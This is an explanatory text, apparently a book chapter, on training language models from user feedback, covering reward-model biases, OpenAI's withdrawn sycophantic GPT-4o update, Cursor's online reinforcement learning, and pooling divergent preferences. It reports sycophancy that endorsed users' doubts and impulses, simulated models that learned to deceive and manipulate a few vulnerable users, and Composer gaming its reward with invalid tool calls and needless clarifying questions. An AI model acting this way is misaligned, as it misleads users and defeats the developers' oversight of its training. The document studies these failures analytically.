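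Written criteria don't solve the problem. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained models on medical and scientific questions, using a language model to check each answer against a list of requirements. On a separate set of medical questions, a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then fell, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. On scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. Ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the requirements at each step usually reduced the decline but didn't stop it.

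Meta's ceiling is one of several ways to decide when to stop training. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes others that use the models' internal activity, for example to estimate how uncertain the reward model is about a text. Such an estimate could flag individual replies that the reward model can't score reliably, whereas a win rate is a single number for a whole version.

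### Four biases in user signals

In a small study, Nie and colleagues found that their models of continued conversation and thumbs up largely agreed with the annotator-trained reward model on which versions were better. They still decided not to use any user-signal model directly in reinforcement learning, because of version 12 and four biases.

Users rarely give a thumbs up to a clarifying question. They wait to rate the answer that follows, so the model learns to prefer a long answer now over a question that might lead to a better one. Users also tend to react at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common, much as Meta AI's users gave hearts to farewells.

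The other two biases come from the conversation rather than the reply. The share of positive reactions differs between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and requests for pictures, so a model can predict reactions by recognising the type. It can also rely too much on how happy the user seemed in earlier messages.

The team kept the continuation and thumbs-up models only as extra scores for ranking candidate replies, then trained the policy to imitate the highest-ranked ones. Because all the candidates answer the same message, this helps with the second pair of biases, but not the first, since one candidate may be a clarifying question and another a flattering goodbye. Ranking still limits the damage because it can only pick from replies the models already write, whereas reinforcement learning can make a rare kind of reply common.

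### English replies to Hindi messages

Annotators' comparisons also produced biases. The preference reward model favoured English replies to Hindi messages, and the chatbot sometimes answered Hindi speakers in English or added translations they hadn't asked for. Some of these replies would have counted as improvements in a win rate computed with that reward model.

The team collected extra preference pairs to correct the reward model and added examples of the failure to the policy's training data. On a set of difficult cases, the share of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%. On a separate measure, the share of replies to Hindi messages that were in the right language rose from 62% to 86% between versions 13 and 15, which still left about one in seven in the wrong language.

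### Why role-play looked difficult

Reinforcement learning is most useful on prompts where the policy still does badly. A common way to find them is to generate several replies to each prompt and choose the prompts with the lowest average reward-model score. When Nie and colleagues tried this, role-play and romantic conversations were selected four times as often as they should have been. Longer conversations systematically got lower scores, whether or not the replies were worse.

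This happens because training on pairs leaves an arbitrary constant in the scores for each context. Suppose three replies to a role-play prompt score −3.1, −3.0 and −2.9, while three replies to a request for advice score 4, 1 and −2. The role-play prompt has the lower average, −3 compared with 1, but the policy has little to learn from comparing its replies because they are almost equally good. It can learn more from the advice replies, which differ greatly.

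The team therefore switched to choosing prompts whose scores varied most from reply to reply. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the variance of those scores, so conversation length no longer distorts the choice in the same way. The method can still miss prompts where every reply is equally bad. The team doesn't report an A/B test of this change alone.

The same flaw may remain in another part of the cycle. When the team selects replies for the policy to imitate, it keeps the best candidate for a prompt only if its score passes a threshold, which is the same for every prompt in the published procedure. If long conversations get lower scores regardless of the quality of the replies, good replies to them will miss the threshold more often, and the policy will be trained on fewer examples of how to continue a long role-play.

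## Thumbs ratings and the flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

People use Meta's characters for entertainment and often want agreeable replies. ChatGPT, OpenAI's general assistant, also answers questions about medicines, debts and divorces. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its replies. The company withdrew the update within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

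The update changed GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear the model was misbehaving, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before a conversation. On Monday, April 28, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Besides flattering people, the withdrawn version had endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

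### Good test results and a bad feeling

Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test on a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version. Some of the staff who try out each model by hand said it felt slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

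According to a New York Times investigation, reprinted in Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, four employees said that users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy, but OpenAI says its hands-on testers never explicitly flagged it. The accounts differ on how clear the warning was, but in both it came from staff rather than the metrics.

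### What OpenAI established and what it suspects

In the April 2025 update, OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

OpenAI is less certain about the cause. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its longer post of May 2 more cautiously gives an "early assessment" that the changes may have combined to cause the problem. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs ratings probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

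OpenAI does not say in either post what the primary reward was, how much weight each reward had, or how much more the new version flattered people than the old one. Repeating the training without the thumbs reward would directly test its effect, but OpenAI reports no such experiment.

Some of the trouble began before the update. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), another reprint of the investigation, in The Star, reports that OpenAI's leaders were getting puzzling emails in March from people who felt ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The version OpenAI restored may therefore have had a milder form of the same fault.

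### How small rewards add up

Suppose the primary reward scores a frank reply 0.4 points above a flattering one. A company makes two changes that each add 0.25 points to the flattering reply's score. Either change alone leaves the frank reply ahead by 0.15, but together they put the flattering reply ahead by 0.10.

Training can turn these small gaps into large differences in behaviour. In the ideal case, training with the usual drift penalty multiplies the model's starting odds of writing one reply rather than the other by e^(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. The table assumes that β is 0.1 and that the starting model writes each reply half the time.

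| Rewards in use | Lead of the frank reply | Flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| Primary reward only | 0.40 | 2% |
| Primary reward and either change | 0.15 | 18% |
| Primary reward and both changes | −0.10 | 73% |

A team that tested either change alone would see training reduce flattery, though by less than before, and might approve both.

These numbers are invented, but Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove the general rule for idealised training in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Training makes agreement with a false belief more common exactly when agreeing replies have a higher average value of e^(score/β) than correcting ones. If training is gentle, this depends on which kind of reply has the higher average score. If it is aggressive, a few flattering replies with very high scores can be enough to make agreement more common.

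They then measured how often real reward models have this fault. For each question in which a user stated a mistaken belief, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. As N rose, best-of-N sampling made a model agree more on those questions and less on the others.

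Shapira and colleagues propose penalizing replies that agree with a false belief, by just enough to stop training from making such replies more common. In the example with both changes, a penalty of 0.10 points would return flattery to its starting rate of 50%, still far above the 2% reached with the primary reward alone. Shapira and colleagues haven't trained a model with this penalty, and they warn that it needs a program to detect agreement, whose mistakes a policy could learn to exploit.

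### Whether people prefer agreement

Well before the update, researchers suspected that human ratings reward telling users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the replies in 15,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's annotators on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then tested which features predicted the annotators' choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. Truthful replies were also more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

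They also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply scored higher 45% of the time. This was a stress test, because the researchers had chosen each agreeing reply as the best of 4,096 attempts. Crowd workers who couldn't look anything up also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

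Those workers were judging replies to somebody else's mistake, while ChatGPT users who give a thumbs up or down are often judging replies to their own. Shapira and colleagues suspect that people prefer agreement more strongly when they rate replies to prompts they wrote themselves, but neither study tested this.

More recent evidence makes the preference look weaker and less uniform. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophantic only if the situation calls for correction or doubt. Anthropic's annotators preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of 18,060 comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' replies, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by annotators in five countries.

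Much of this preference was for agreement with people who were right. The datasets differed most when users were wrong about a moral or personal matter. In those cases, the gap was 23.4 points in favour of agreement on Chatbot Arena and 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment. The results may depend as much on whom a company asks, and how, as on any general human taste for flattery.

The problem remains when a language model judges the replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write marking criteria for values such as supportiveness and empathy, then trained a small model on the resulting scores. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views". Across 20 values selected as likely to encourage agreement, the trained models agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases when the criteria emphasised the value and 36.9% when they emphasised its opposite. Across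 20 values picked at random, emphasising the value increased inappropriate agreement for some and reduced it for others.

### Approval now and judgement later

People can like a reply when they read it and later wish they had not followed it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this risk in advice about personal conflicts in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum's users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average.

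They then had 800 Americans discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. On seven-point scales, people who got the endorsing chatbot felt about 1.0 point more in the right and were about 0.5 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 0.46 points higher for quality and were 0.61 points more inclined to use it again. A reward based on thumbs ratings would therefore favour the endorsing chatbot, even though it made people less willing to repair the relationship.

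In two further experiments, 1,605 people read replies about imagined disputes, and the effects on their judgement were larger. The reply's tone, warm or neutral, made no detectable difference to how right people felt. This matters to OpenAI, whose testers had mainly noticed the tone, because a model can become less gushing and still agree too much.

Cheng and colleagues compared approving replies with disapproving ones, so it is unclear how flattery compares with a neutral reply. They also questioned people immediately, so they couldn't tell whether anyone later regretted the advice.

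Anthropic's thumbs data give limited evidence of that later judgement. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search over 500,000 user-rated Claude conversations for ones that could distort someone's beliefs, values or actions, for instance by confirming a conspiracy theory or scripting a message to an ex-partner. Such conversations had a higher share of thumbs up than average. But in some of them, the transcript showed that the user had already acted on Claude's advice in a way that didn't fit their values. Some of these users had sent a message that Claude drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me". When users had acted in this way, the share of thumbs up was well below average.

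Part of that drop results from the selection method, because the researchers identified these cases partly by the regret users expressed. Regret is also an incomplete guide, because people who had come to believe something false during the conversation still gave more thumbs up than average, and most showed no sign of doubt.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but how it measures this matters. Chai chose retention as its main goal. If the New York Times account is right, though, people came back more often to the flattering ChatGPT, so a reward for daily visits would have favoured the same update. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who noticed the flattery and stopped conversing with the chatbot but kept using it for practical tasks, so a retention figure would not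 show their dislike.

### One button for every kind of question

Thumbs ratings are harder to interpret for a general assistant because agreeing with the user does much more harm in some conversations than in others. Encouragement does little harm to someone drafting a birthday speech, and someone who wants company may reasonably want warmth. But habitual encouragement is dangerous in a medical conversation. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg example in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness for a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for them.

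The thumbs button records all these reactions in the same way. If most agreeable replies that get a thumbs up are agreeing with something true or harmless, a reward model can learn to score agreement highly, including in cases where agreeing is bad. This can happen even if every label in its training data is reasonable.

Average ratings can also hide rare harm. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorting users' beliefs in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary Claude conversations. Even if all of those users gave a thumbs down, the approval rate would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points, and a slightly friendlier tone in other conversations could easily offset that. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes simulations in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies. The model learned to recognise those users from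 the conversation and behaved normally with everyone else.

The mix of conversations changes too. OpenAI says that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a main focus of its safety work.

### New release tests and newer models

OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to block a release over problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even if the A/B test looks good and the only evidence is its staff's impressions. It planned to let volunteers try some versions early, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It also said it would offer several default personalities, because one can't suit 500 million weekly users.

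Models still differ widely in how often they give in to users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to invite undue agreement, and the share of replies that gave in ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. The models tested included GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which now have successors. A low share doesn't prove good judgement, because the measure doesn't penalise a model for contradicting people who are right. On average, the models gave in to 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% from users who seemed open to it.

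The same tests support OpenAI's suspicion about memory. When the researchers put a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message, undue agreement rose in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect. The profiles were synthetic, and the increase was only 2 to 4 points when a long conversation separated the profile from the message, so the effect in everyday use may be smaller.

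## Accepted and kept code as the reward in Cursor

Cursor is a code editor that uses language models to help programmers write software. SpaceX bought the company behind it in August 2026 and renamed the product Grok Build on November 30, as Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports. Cursor's Tab function suggests a small change while a programmer is typing, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. Its agent edits files and runs commands to carry out a written request, such as fixing a bug. Composer is Cursor's own model for the agent.

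Nextdoor, Chai and Meta trained reward models to predict what people would do. For Tab, Cursor instead uses what users actually did, with a fixed rule that sets the reward according to whether the user accepted a suggestion. Cursor also trains Composer on what users did, although a language model may help to interpret their replies.

### When a suggestion is worth showing

Tab runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, more than 400 million times a day. It is often impossible to guess what the programmer will do next, and a wrong suggestion is distracting, so the model has to learn when to suggest nothing.

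Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the idea with a simple reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. Showing a suggestion earns more than showing nothing only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. A company that wanted a different threshold, t, would set the reward to 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection.

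Tab couldn't learn when to show no suggestion from preference pairs, because the scores they produce have an arbitrary zero point, and here a score of zero has to mean showing nothing. It can learn this from yes/no signals, which tend to reflect the context more than the suggested text. That tendency even helps, because Tab has to recognise moments when any suggestion would be unwelcome.

Training on the simple reward would push the model towards short, obvious suggestions. Suppose a ten-line suggestion has a 40% chance of acceptance, while its first line alone has a 90% chance. The average reward would be 0.15 for the full suggestion and 0.65 for the single line. Jain says the reward Cursor actually uses is more complicated and accounts for the suggestion's size and the possibility of jumping to another place in the code and suggesting more there.

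### Training without a predictor

GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, handled the same problem with a separate model. According to Jain, the programmer Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that Copilot ran a logistic regression on 11 features and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Jain's best guess is that the score predicted acceptance. The features Jain names, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, describe the situation rather than the suggestion. A filter built only on features like these could be used to decide whether to interrupt the user, but not to choose between two suggestions.

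Cursor wanted to change what the model suggested instead of filtering it afterwards. It used a policy-gradient method, which makes each suggestion more likely if its reward was positive and less likely if it was negative. The method rests on a theorem:

slope of the average reward = average of [reward × slope of ln(probability of the suggestion)],

where each slope describes the effect of small changes to the model's weights. The right-hand side needs rewards only for suggestions that users saw, so no one has to predict how they would have reacted to others.

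But those suggestions must come from the current version of the model. After each update, Cursor has to release the new version and collect reactions to it, which took 1.5 to 2 hours when Jain described it. In return, Cursor avoids a reward model's errors. Direct human feedback was too expensive for Christiano and colleagues in 2017, but Cursor's users provide it for free as they work.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was fewer interruptions. For example, if the old model showed 100 suggestions and users accepted 25, the new one would show 79 and users would still accept about 25, while rejections would fall from 75 to 54. Jain gives no margins of error and doesn't report whether users kept the code. Pressing Tab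 to accept a suggestion is as immediate a signal as clicking on a subject line, and a programmer can do it before finding out whether the code works.

### Code that stays in the project

Composer's training relies mainly on simulation. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further training on text and code, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe an additional stage that uses real conversations. They argue that a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer.

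Each cycle begins with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version. Cursor converts the users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model's weights and tests the new version. If nothing has become significantly worse, it releases that version. The cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the training data close to the current model's behaviour. Jackson and colleagues say that older data would increase the risk of over-optimization.

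They report an A/B test of Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

The gains are small, and Jackson and colleagues publish neither starting levels nor margins of error. If the change is relative and 80% of edits had stayed before, for example, 81.8% stayed afterwards. The first two measures also resemble the signals Cursor trains on, so they are better evidence that the training achieved its aim than that the software improved in other ways. Faster replies may have prevented some of the complaints.

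In a separate post, Cursor explains how it measures its agent's quality. The "Keep Rate" is the share of the agent's changes that remain in the user's code after fixed intervals. Calculating it requires no learned model. To measure satisfaction, Cursor has a language model read the user's next messages for signs that the agent did its job, such as moving on to another feature, or that it didn't, such as pasting in an error report.

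A reward model predicts a reaction, whereas that language model interprets one that has already happened. It can still misread people, and a policy trained on its judgments could learn to exploit the mistakes. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether it supplies any of Composer's rewards.

Kept code is better evidence than accepted code because the user has had time to run it. But users can also keep code because they haven't looked at it closely, or delete it because the plan changed. Training also runs in five-hour cycles, and Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of an edit, so a security hole that someone discovers a month later comes too late to affect that round of training.

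### Broken commands and needless questions

Composer learned two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands it issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call, so Composer received no penalty for it. If the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, attempting a task with a 20% chance of success gives an average reward of −0.6, which is worse than having the example discarded. Composer therefore learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

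Tab had learned to stay silent for the same reason, but Cursor had intended silence to earn zero reward. Serban and colleagues also biased their training data by dropping conversations that users hadn't scored, but their users determined which conversations were dropped, whereas Cursor's policy could determine which of its own failures counted. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples.

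In the second, subtler case, part of the reward came from the edits Composer made. It couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written, so it learned to respond to risky requests with clarifying questions. Cursor wants such questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward kept favouring more of them, and the share of responses with edits would have continued to fall steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stop it, but hasn't published the new formula.

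The thumbs ratings in Meta's character chat had the opposite bias and discouraged clarifying questions. A programmer might want the same question in either product, but whether training encourages it depends on how the company scores replies that postpone the answer.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users but also harder to sustain, because people with work to do won't tolerate it. That is true only if the reward reflects their annoyance. A user who got a broken command was probably displeased, but Cursor had discarded that example. The argument also assumes that users dislike the behaviour, yet many liked the flattering version of ChatGPT, whose behaviour OpenAI later judged harmful.

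### Fitting the agent to an organization

Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations or kinds of work, though Jackson and colleagues report no results yet. One company may keep a change that another would rewrite to match its own conventions. Because the reward comes from what people do with the code, Cursor could train on one organization's interactions without writing new guidelines for annotators.

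The difficulty is getting enough data. Cursor describes the training signal as noisy and says it takes large batches to make progress. An organization with 1% of Cursor's traffic would need 500 hours, or about three weeks, to produce as much data as all of Cursor's users produce in five hours. Feedback will become less frequent as tasks get longer, although each reaction should be more informative because the user will be judging a finished piece of work.

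### Whether chat votes predict programmers' choices

A company can learn preferences more cheaply from votes on chatbot answers than from running a product with millions of users. The best-known collection of votes comes from Chatbot Arena, where users vote without knowing which model wrote which reply. If programmers wanted the same things from an editor as these voters want from a chatbot, a company could rely on those votes.

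*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a free extension for the code editor VS Code. It showed completions from two different models at the same time, one above the other in random order. Pressing Tab accepted the upper one and Shift+Tab the lower one, and each acceptance counted as a vote. In three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models. Users typically took seven seconds to choose, and well under 1% of the suggestions led to a vote.

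Later projects changed what people could see or how the researchers scored the code. In *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025), people requested programs in a chat, and the site ran both models' code so they could try the results before voting. The ranking used 4,731 votes on ten models. When two experienced programmers judged a sample of 470 conversations again, they agreed with the original votes 80% and 86% of the time. *EDIT-Bench* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected real requests to edit code but scored 40 models by whether their edits passed tests rather than by votes.

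Each team then compared its ranking of models with existing ones.

| Ranking | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Arena | Chatbot Arena, coding questions | 0.62 |
| Copilot Arena | Chatbot Arena, all questions | 0.48 |
| Copilot Arena | Three test-based benchmarks | −0.15 to 0.10 |
| BigCodeArena | Chatbot Arena, coding questions | 0.68 |
| BigCodeArena | BigCodeBench, a set of tests | 0.43 |
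| EDIT-Bench | Chatbot Arena, coding questions | 0.11 |

Chat votes about code give some information about what programmers accept in an editor. A correlation of 0.62 typically means two rankings put about seven in ten pairs of models in the same order. But with only ten models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.9, so the difference between 0.62 and 0.48 is no evidence that coding votes predict better than general ones. BigCodeArena's somewhat higher figure is unsurprising because its users were also chatting.

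Every request in Copilot Arena came with existing code, while only 40% of the coding questions in Chatbot Arena did. Only 2.6% of Chatbot Arena's coding questions asked a model to fill a gap in the code. The kind of work also affected which model people preferred. When Chi and colleagues compared work on websites and servers with algorithm problems, 28 of 90 win rates between models differed by more than about 17 percentage points. Only six differed by that much when they compared Python with other languages. Some of the 28 differences are probably due to chance, because algorithm problems made up only 18% of the data, or about 46 votes for an average pair of models.

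### Preferred code and correct code

Tests can check whether code does what the programmer asked, which a vote can't establish. EDIT-Bench had a correlation of only 0.11 with the chat votes, but it also agreed only weakly with two other sets of tests, at 0.24 and 0.32. Differences between the tasks must therefore explain part of the low correlation with the votes, which doesn't by itself show that people prefer code that doesn't work.

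Votes and tests can disagree for good reasons. A completion with a small mistake fails a test, but a programmer may accept it and correct the mistake in seconds. Someone who only reads the code can also overlook a serious error. Zhuo and colleagues asked 15 language models to predict users' votes, first from the code alone and then with the results of running it. Thirteen predicted better with the results, including GPT-4o, whose accuracy rose from 54.6% to 63.8% with ties as a third possible answer. The voters had seen the programs run, and much of what they were judging wasn't visible in the code.

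Programmers also want more than working code. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 automatic judges predicted individual choices between completions, edits and chat answers, with about 500 choices of each kind. The best judges were right 68% of the time on completions, 67% on chat answers and 56% on edits, even after the researchers excluded verdicts that changed when they swapped the order of the two texts. The two reward models among the judges scored between 46% and 61%.

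The judges' errors varied with the setting. For completions, they gave more weight than programmers did to whether the code worked, and less to whether it was clear. In one example, the programmer chose a completion that spelled out its starting case, while five of eight judges preferred a more compact version. For chat answers, the judges overvalued explanations and undervalued details specific to the user's problem.

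Cursor uses both kinds of evidence. The company says that CursorBench, its own set of tests, takes tasks from its engineers' real sessions and covers code quality and interaction as well as correctness. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Composer 2.5's training rewarded brevity and elegance in addition to success. Tests can block a version that users like but that writes faulty code, if someone has thought to test for the fault. Users' edits can reveal problems that no one wrote a test for, such as code that works but doesn't fit the rest of the project.

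## What one reward model does when users disagree

If a company trained one reward model on the choices of programmers who follow different conventions, the labels for similar edits would conflict. A reward model gives each text a single score, so that score would have to be a compromise between the programmers' preferences.

Suppose 70% of an app's users always prefer a casual reply to a formal one, and 30% always prefer the formal one. The pooled labels favour the casual reply 70% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the loss is smallest when the predicted probability matches that share, which requires a score gap of

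ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85.

The score gap would also be 0.85 if every user chose the casual reply 70% of the time, and the casual reply would then always be the more likely choice. When the population is divided, it is the wrong reply for three users in ten, but best-of-N sampling still gives it to all of them because it always picks the reply with the higher score. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. With a drift penalty of 0.1, ideal training multiplies the odds of a casual reply by e^(0.85/0.1), or nearly 5,000.

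Suppose 70% of choices favor one response over another. Users may be split into two fixed camps, or each user may pick that response 70% of the time. Without records of who made each choice, these two populations produce identical data. Records would show which case applies, because two choices by the same person always agree in the first case but agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²) in the second.

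### Strong and weak preferences

Pooling also loses the strength of people's preferences. Suppose 60% of users gain 4 units of benefit from reply A compared with reply B, while the other 40% lose 20 units. If each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry rule, people in the larger group choose A 98% of the time and people in the smaller group almost never do. Reply A wins 59% of the pooled comparisons and gets the higher score. Yet its average effect is

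0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 20 = −5.6.

If the smaller group lost 200 units instead of 20, the labels would hardly change, because those users already chose B almost every time.

The calculation assumes that a unit of benefit to one person equals a unit of benefit to another. Comparisons can't establish this, because they only show how each person ranks replies. Someone who rejects the assumption can object to the outcome if the 40% lose something important, such as correct medical advice, and the 60% gain a friendlier tone.

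### Hidden context and the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the chooser's identity, mood or instructions. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of the students are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Training on everyone's pooled feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. Poorer students then miss information about how to pay for university, while most students are only spared a little reading.

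Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a pooled reward model ranks texts by their Borda count, the score used in an old voting rule, when data is unlimited and every pair is compared equally often. A text's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other texts.

The rule can produce odd results with three or more candidates. Suppose 60% of users rank a casual reply first, a formal one second and a very formal one last. The other 40% rank the formal reply first, the very formal one second and the casual one last.

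| Reply | Wins against casual | Wins against formal | Wins against very formal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Formal | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Very formal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The formal reply gets the highest score, although 60% of users prefer the casual one. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these figures predicts a 58% chance that a user will choose formal over casual, when the true figure is 40%. If the company had left out the very formal reply, the casual reply would have scored highest. The scores therefore depend on which replies people compared, as well as on what people like.

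Users can change which reply wins by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who like casual replies falsely claimed to prefer the very formal reply to the formal one, the formal reply's average would fall to 40% and the casual reply would win. Paid annotators have little reason to do this, but people who care about how a chatbot handles politics might.

The Borda count also explains why strong preferences have so little influence. According to Siththaranjan and colleagues, using it is equivalent to replacing each person's benefit from a text with that text's percentile among all the candidates, then averaging the percentiles. A reply that ruins someone's week and one that mildly annoys them can both be at the bottom of that person's list. Discounting strong preferences hurts the students with the most at stake in the Pell Grant example, but it can also protect everyone else from a few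 people with extreme demands.

When people's departures from the average follow the same random pattern for every text, scores learned from pooled comparisons rank texts by their average benefit. Ordinary carelessness may come close to meeting this condition, but a lasting split over religion or tone does not. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, in general, no method can always recover the order of average benefits from anonymous comparisons, however many there are.

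### How far short of the best average

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how large the loss can be in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit the method delivers. In their model, each reply is worth between 0 and 1 to each person, and a number k sets how reliably people choose the reply they value more. At k = 5, someone who values one reply at 1 and another at 0 chooses the first 99.3% of the time.

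If each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible replies, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)),

which is 2.5 at k = 5. An example shows why. Suppose 9% of people value reply A at 1 and every other reply at 0, while 91% value A at 0 and every other reply at 0.04. The small group chooses A almost every time. The large group barely cares and chooses against A only 55% of the time. Reply A therefore wins about half its comparisons, like every other reply, and nothing in the data sets it apart. But its average value is 0.09, compared with about 0.036 for the others.

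Standard training with a pooled reward model can do worse than this minimum. Without a limit on drift, its worst case is at most the square of the formula, or 6.4 at k = 5, according to Gölz and colleagues. With a limit on drift, the worst case can grow exponentially with k. This can happen when most comparisons involve a reply that the policy rarely writes. The reward model fits those comparisons well at the expense of the replies the policy usually writes, and may rank those usual replies in the wrong order.

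An alternative called Nash learning reaches the best possible guarantee. It searches for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against any rival within the same drift limit, so it doesn't need to reduce people's choices to one score per text. These results are all worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues did not measure the loss in any real product. A distortion of 2.5 could still leave users with as little as 40% of the benefit they could have had.

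A company might prefer to protect its least satisfied users instead of maximizing an average, but that goal is hard to define because each user's scores have an arbitrary zero point. Adding 5 to all of one person's scores can change who counts as least satisfied without changing any prediction. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that weighted averages are the only way to combine users' rewards that leads to the same best policy regardless of which equally valid set of scores a developer uses.

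### Scores with a spread

A reward model can at least flag texts that people disagree about. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that output a range of possible scores for each text instead of one number. The range is wider for a reply that some people love and others hate than for one that everyone finds acceptable.

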